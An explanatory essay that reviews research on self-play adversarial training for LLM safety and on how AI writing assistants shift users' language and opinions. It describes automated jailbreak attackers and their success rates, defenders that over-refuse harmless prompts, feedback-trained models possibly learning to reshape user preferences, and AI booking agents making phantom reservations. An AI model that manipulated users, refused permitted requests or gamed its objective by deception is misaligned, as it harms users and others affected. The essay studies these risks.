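A defender that is safe at the equilibrium also may not be useful. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, show that a defender that always refuses can be part of an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no reply scores better than a refusal, the defender gains nothing by answering. The theorem alone does not rule this out, but Self-RedTeam's harmless prompts and its penalty for needless refusals are meant to prevent it.

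The largest gap is between the equilibrium described in the theorem and the result of training. In the latest version of their paper, Liu and colleagues state that the theorem is "not a guarantee of convergence". They also train with additional rewards, such as the attacker's bonus, which they treat as approximate constraints on a zero-sum game. They cite as encouraging evidence that the defender's replies to its own attacker become almost 100% harmless. But a defender can evidently beat the attacker it trained with and remain vulnerable to others. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with their main method still gave harmful answers to 49% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a public benchmark. At an equilibrium that covered those prompts, the figure would be close to zero.

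Even at an equilibrium, the guarantee would cover only prompts that the attacker can produce, and the training used single prompts rather than long conversations. Safety would also be measured by WildGuard, so the guarantee would not cover any kind of harm that WildGuard fails to detect. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third role, an evaluator that improves during training. Harmful answers are also only part of safety. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved agents' own actions, such as breaking into outside computer systems.

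Jaques's claims in the FAR.AI talk were more cautious than its title suggests. She said the game was "at least pointing us in the right direction" and that the defender is fully safe "if the game converges". Her ICLR abstract omits this condition and describes a procedure that "can produce a provably safe LLM". The theorem describes an idealised end point, and nobody has proved that any model trained this way is safe.

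### How much safer the models became

Jaques told the workshop that harmful outputs fell by up to 95% compared with models trained with RLHF, while refusals rose by only 5%. In her closing sentence, she described the result as "95% safer than RLHF without impacting capabilities", leaving out "up to".

The latest version of the paper shows where such figures come from. The table gives results for Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. "Fixed attacks" is a comparison model trained only to defend, on a fixed set of prompts. This model and the self-play model also trained on ordinary chat examples to preserve their conversational ability. The first five rows give the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

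| Test | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, plain requests | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 23.7 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 |
| DAN, adversarial | 54.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 25.9 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered | 98.4 | 94.1 | 93.6 |

The 95% headline figure is close to a best case. It matches the first row, where the requests are undisguised and the original model already refused most of them. On the four adversarial tests, self-play reduced harmful answers by 44% to 68%. The reductions were smaller for two Qwen models, at 41% to 43% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 33% to 38% for the 3-billion-parameter one.

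The 5% is closer to a worst case. It matches the fall from 98.4% to 93.6% in the last row, while the two Qwen models lost only 1.3 and 2.6 points. In a separate comparison in the same paper, though, the self-play version of Llama answered 90.8% of these prompts, a fall of nearly 8 points.

Training on fixed attacks produced the same 95% reduction, so that figure doesn't show that the game helped. Self-play's clearest advantage was on WildJailbreak, where it led to 14% to 18% fewer harmful answers than fixed attacks across the three models. It did slightly worse on DAN for all three. The game made more difference without the chat examples. In that case, 14.0% of Llama's answers on WildJailbreak were harmful with self-play, compared with 34.5% with fixed attacks, but the self-play model answered only 85.2% of the harmless prompts, while the model trained on fixed attacks answered 95.2%.

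Private reasoning helped Llama avoid needless refusals. When Liu and colleagues removed it from the self-play model without chat examples, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 85.2% to 52.8%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered about the same share with or without private reasoning.

Scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, fell by 6 to 9 points in every RLHF-trained model the researchers tested, so the phrase "without impacting capabilities" is too strong. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, moved by less than a point.

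Other researchers have measured smaller gains. La Malfa and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak by 7% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 19% for the 7-billion one, whereas Liu and colleagues' own figures imply 38% and 43%. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), by Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues working at Meta, bears more directly on Jaques's argument about users who adapt. It tested models with PAIR and TAP, two automated methods that keep revising a readable prompt in response to the model's replies. Self-RedTeam reduced PAIR's success rate against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 45.0% to 37.2% and TAP's from 48.8% to 40.3%, about 17% in each case. The reductions for Llama were larger, at 44% and 30%. The training helps, but a persistent attacker can still often succeed.

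### Separate players and a game that is not zero-sum

Some of Self-RedTeam's weakness may come from using one network as both attacker and defender. When an attack succeeds, training pushes the network both to produce more attacks like it and to resist them. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these updates interfere with each other and leave the attacker too weak to test the defender. They instead froze the original model and gave each side its own small set of trainable parameters. Against the original 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, their attackers succeeded 35% and 24% of the time, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's. But a stronger attacker did not always produce a better defender, since at 14 billion parameters Self-RedTeam's defender was safer on most tests.

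Paulus and colleagues' method, AdvGame, uses two entirely separate models and also changes the game. They object that in a zero-sum game the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of declining. Their attacker instead earns reward when the defender mistakes one kind of request for the other, either complying with a harmful request or deflecting a harmless one. When a request is harmful, the defender should offer safe information on a related subject rather than simply refuse.

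The method also has the judge compare two replies and pick the better one, because language models are unreliable at giving a single reply a numerical score. As in RLHF, the method uses the Bradley–Terry formula and a KL penalty, with a separate penalty for each player. Paulus and colleagues show that this game has exactly one equilibrium, but they do not claim that the defender is perfectly safe there. The KL penalty rules out perfect safety, because the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by a positive number and so cannot reduce it to zero. With their setting of β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 would divide the odds of an unsafe reply by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

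Paulus and colleagues compared the methods on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then removed parts of AdvGame one at a time. The figures are percentages of adversarial prompts that led to harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker does not improve | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
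| AdvGame, judge scores one reply at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame, no averaging over recent versions | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The averaging in the last row steadies the training by using a running average of each player's recent versions to generate the prompts and replies. AdvGame also reduced the success rates of PAIR and TAP against this model to 7.2% and 10.0%. But it can also make a model refuse many more harmless prompts. The Llama version answered only 69.9% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 98.8% for the original.

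These results support Jaques's case for an attacker that keeps learning, since harmful answers on WildJailbreak roughly doubled without one. But harmful answers rose much further without the pairwise judge or the averaging, so reliable scoring and stable training contributed more to safety in this experiment than the attacker's ability to adapt.

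## How people change when they use AI

Attackers adapt to a chatbot on purpose, but Jaques also worries that chatbots may change ordinary users without their noticing. In March 2026 she discussed this with NBC News and in an online thread about *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, a study she co-wrote (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026). She claimed that a model trained on feedback cannot distinguish between satisfying people and making them easier to satisfy.

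Suppose users rate a writing assistant 6 out of 10 on average. It could reach 8 by learning to write as they do, or by gradually getting them used to the way it already writes. The reward is the same either way, so it doesn't favor learning users' style over changing their taste.

### What happened to people's writing

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, while the other 45 wrote alone. Twenty-eight of the 55 generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and the other 27 relied on it heavily.

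Another OpenAI model judged the heavy users' essays neutral 69% more often than those of people who wrote alone. The heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else and reported struggling just as much.

The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants decided how heavily to use it. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would remove this problem. If the only difference were that undecided people used the model more, the light users would be less neutral than the control group, and the share of neutral essays among all 55 would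 match the control group's. The questionnaire before the task asked about attitudes to AI and writing habits but not about money and happiness, so the study cannot show that anyone's essay departed from what that person believed.

The second part of the study avoids the problem of self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students had each drafted an opinion piece on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, all small models that newer ones have since overtaken. To measure how much the vocabulary changed, they used a relative of the KL divergence. If P and Q are the word frequencies before and after revision, and M is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

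½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M).

The measure is zero when the frequencies are identical. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. When asked for a general revision, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's essays exceeded 0.7. The students' revisions also changed the meaning in various directions, whereas all three models moved the essays in the same direction, often towards supporting self-driving cars. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) describes a similar convergence in personal narratives, where three models shifted all 13 selected markers of style the same way.

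One student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to revise for grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but still concluded that America was not ready, so the argument contradicted itself.

Abdulhai and colleagues overstate how much models change essays when told to change little. For "minimal" edits, they told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which invites extensive changes. The grammar prompt was much narrower and had smaller effects. Without the expert's comments, GPT-5 mini shifted the meaning by 0.051 on one measure when revising for grammar, compared with 0.240 for "minimal" edits and 0.361 when expanding the essay. On a second measure, adding the comments roughly tripled the shift from its grammar edits, which is unsurprising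 because the comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording.

Earlier models also appeared to preserve meaning fairly well. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT. The texts became much more alike in style, but 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning, where 1 means identical. Such scores can be high even when a rewrite reverses the argument, because a sentence and its opposite usually concern the same things.

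The third part is about professionals. A detection tool flagged 21% of the 75,000 peer reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated, which the conference forbade. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the reviews of about 9,000 papers that had one human review and one AI review. They write in their abstract that the AI scores were "a full point higher", but the averages in their results are 4.43 and 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, a gap of 0.3 points or 7%.

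The AI reviews criticised clarity 58% less often than the other reviews and praised reproducibility more than twice as often. Both sets covered the same papers, so differences in the papers cannot explain this. Differences between the reviewers might explain it, since people who break the rules to save time may also be more lenient.

### Whether feedback is the cause

The study documents changes in texts but does not test whether RLHF caused them, which would require comparing the same model before and after RLHF on the same essays. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest RLHF only as a possible cause, reasoning that a model rewarded for pleasing people in general may learn to write whatever most people find convincing. They compare the result to clickbait. Jaques was firmer in the abstract of her 2026 ICLR talk, where she said she would argue that the distortion "results from" RLHF that fails to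 treat the user as a dynamic agent. Sourati and colleagues point to a different cause, which is present before any feedback. They argue that models favour dominant patterns because they learn to produce statistically likely text.

A larger study by other researchers provides better evidence. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in Britain to write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's rating, bullet points or paragraph, and the writer could edit it. Because every writer produced both versions, the comparison does not depend on who chose to use AI.

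Readers who didn't know which version they were reading rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on scales of 0 to 100. This is the opposite of the neutrality in the money essays from Jaques's study. The instructions may explain the difference, since Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, while participants in Jaques's study could ask for an essay without stating one. Her study therefore doesn't show that AI makes writing more neutral in general.

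Writers chose the AI version over their own 63% of the time, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. Most disliked the idea of AI making them sound more extreme, but in a follow-up, warning writers that it might had no reliable effect on their choices.

Röttger and colleagues then tried to remove the exaggeration. They trained reward models to predict how extreme readers would find a paragraph, had the assistant write several versions, and selected the one predicted to be closest to the writer's own stance. The exaggeration fell by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%. The selected paragraphs sounded less clear and confident, qualities that writers liked. This supports part of Jaques's hypothesis, because if less distorted text wins less approval, training on approval will tend to favour distortion. However,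 the researchers did not compare models with and without RLHF in this experiment.

In another of Röttger and colleagues' experiments, readers moved 1.41 points further towards a paragraph's position when AI had helped write it. This suggests that AI-assisted text can affect opinions, but it doesn't show that models learn to change people. Standard RLHF scores one reply at a time with a fixed reward model. A reply that slowly changed a user's taste would get no higher score for doing so, because the user's more generous ratings would come later and apply to other replies.

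Jaques's concern applies more directly to systems that learn from the same people over many conversations, where an early reply could be rewarded for making later approval easier to win. Repeatedly retraining a model on new ratings could have a similar but slower effect. This complicates the remedy in her ICLR abstract, which is to use methods that adapt to the user online. Such methods, like the personalised reward models from her lab, could better preserve a writer's voice, but they could also give a model more opportunity to shape the user.

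### When everyone else adapts too

The position paper of June 2026 extends the concern from individual users to whole societies. In it, Trivedi, Jaques and three co-authors cite the writing study as evidence that models shift human language towards their own patterns. They argue that a system which satisfies people's existing preferences also shapes what they come to prefer.

The opening example is set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI booking systems learn to make phantom reservations to guarantee their users a table. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices because demand seems high. Although each system does what its objective requires, fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people cannot get dinner.

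Trivedi and colleagues attribute such failures to three assumptions in mainstream AI research:

- **Exogeneity:** what happens in the world does not depend on the policy the system learns.
- **Stationarity:** conditions after deployment match those in training and testing.
- **Singleton framing:** the system acts alone, and other agents are patterns to predict rather than players with strategies of their own.

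The usual mathematical model of RL, a Markov decision process, builds in these assumptions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount on later rewards, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Those probabilities stay fixed whatever policy the agent adopts. In a Markov game, each player has its own actions and rewards, and the next state depends on every player's actions. A booking system that learned from last year's restaurants therefore faces different probabilities once restaurants respond to it. No single policy is best, because each player's best policy depends on the others' policies.

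The train-test-deploy gap is the resulting loss of performance,

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π),

where J_train is the policy π's expected reward under historical conditions and J_deploy is its expected reward after others have adapted.

Suppose a diner has a 60% chance of getting a table, and each phantom booking adds 10 percentage points as long as restaurants do not react. In the historical data, two phantom bookings raise the chance to 80%. Now suppose restaurants' reactions lower the chance by 15 points per phantom booking. The real chance is then 60 + 20 − 30 = 50%, so the gap between the historical and real chances is 30 points. A third phantom booking would raise the chance in training by 10 points and lower the real chance by 5. Trivedi and colleagues call this property "self-undermining".

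A capable AI system provably undermines itself when other players' reactions harm it enough to outweigh its direct gains. The proof does not establish how often this happens, and people's adaptations can also help, as when users learn what a tool does well. Predicting that capable systems will usually undermine themselves requires evidence about particular markets and institutions.

People can also lose skills as they adapt. In the paper's second example, junior radiologists learn from AI annotations while senior ones get out of practice at reading scans unaided. Both groups then confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from their confirmations. The radiologists gradually become less able to catch errors the AI misses, and a benchmark with fixed answers would not detect the decline.

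### Why a good objective may not be enough

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a system that fully meets its specification, including the values written into it, can do harm when the systems around it adapt. The restaurant example supports only a weaker claim, because its objective counts confirmed seats and ignores honesty. A better specification would forbid phantom bookings. A harder case would be assistants that never lie but all book tables the moment they become available, leaving none for people without an assistant. An assistant that held back on its own would disadvantage its users without solving the problem. A rule that kept some tables for walk-ins would apply to every assistant at once, which is why the paper treats institutions as part of AI design.

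Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable system could not predict how everyone would react, because large deployments create situations with no precedent and people respond to predictions about themselves. The reasoning also has to stop somewhere if each side models the other's model of it. These points rule out perfect prediction, but a superintelligence might still predict well enough to avoid most of the harm, and it could train against simulated opponents that adapt, as Jaques's own safety method does. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that even a system that foresaw everything would lack legitimacy if the people affected could not contest its decisions.

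They answer several other objections:

- To the view that one well-aligned system is easier to oversee than many interacting ones, they reply that even a single system has to operate among people, institutions and other algorithms.
- To the view that competition will produce cooperation by itself, they reply that this requires repeated dealings between identifiable partners, and AI systems often interact anonymously.
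- Critics who see no catastrophe so far are referred to pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating, and warned that harmful technology becomes difficult to remove once it is established.
- Training models to be cooperative does not satisfy them, because users and other systems change after the training ends.
- They doubt that existing law is sufficient, since a capable system can find loopholes faster than regulators close them.

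It is still necessary to specify the right objective. A system with the wrong objective can do harm even under good institutions, and Trivedi and colleagues accept that clear specifications of individual behaviour have value. Their own proposal also needs an objective, because they want society to reach good equilibria and avoid bad ones, which requires a measure of how good each one is. They mention two possible measures, the total welfare of all the players and the welfare of the worst-off player.

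Suppose a new system changes the welfare of three groups from 6, 6 and 6 to 10, 10 and 1. Total welfare rises from 18 to 21, but the welfare of the worst-off group falls from 6 to 1. Whether the deployment did harm depends on the measure. Cooperation might offer a fairer way to choose the measure, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

### Training against simulated people

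In the statement for her 2025 AI2050 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, Jaques asks how to make sure AI "helps us rather than manipulates us". She proposes to simulate how people might adapt to AI by training language models that evolve and adapt to one another. Her team would then use these techniques to train an AI that responds safely to any input, personalises to each user and affects the user's behaviour as little as possible. She also wants to give users more control and let them see more of how the system works.

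Simulated users would address the fixed reward model's main weakness, because they could change during training and the developer could penalise the AI for causing the change. This would work only if they changed as real users do. They may not, since models from three companies all pushed varied human essays in the same direction in the writing study. Simulated users built from language models might be similarly uniform, and an AI trained with them could be unprepared for people who react differently. Checking this would require comparing simulated users with real people over weeks or months.

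The goal of minimal influence also needs refining, because a tutor is supposed to change what a student does, and a user may want an assistant to help break a habit. For editing, Abdulhai and colleagues suggest the workable standard of producing what the person would have written with enough time and effort. This standard is harder to apply to a tutor, whose job is to improve what the student would do without help.
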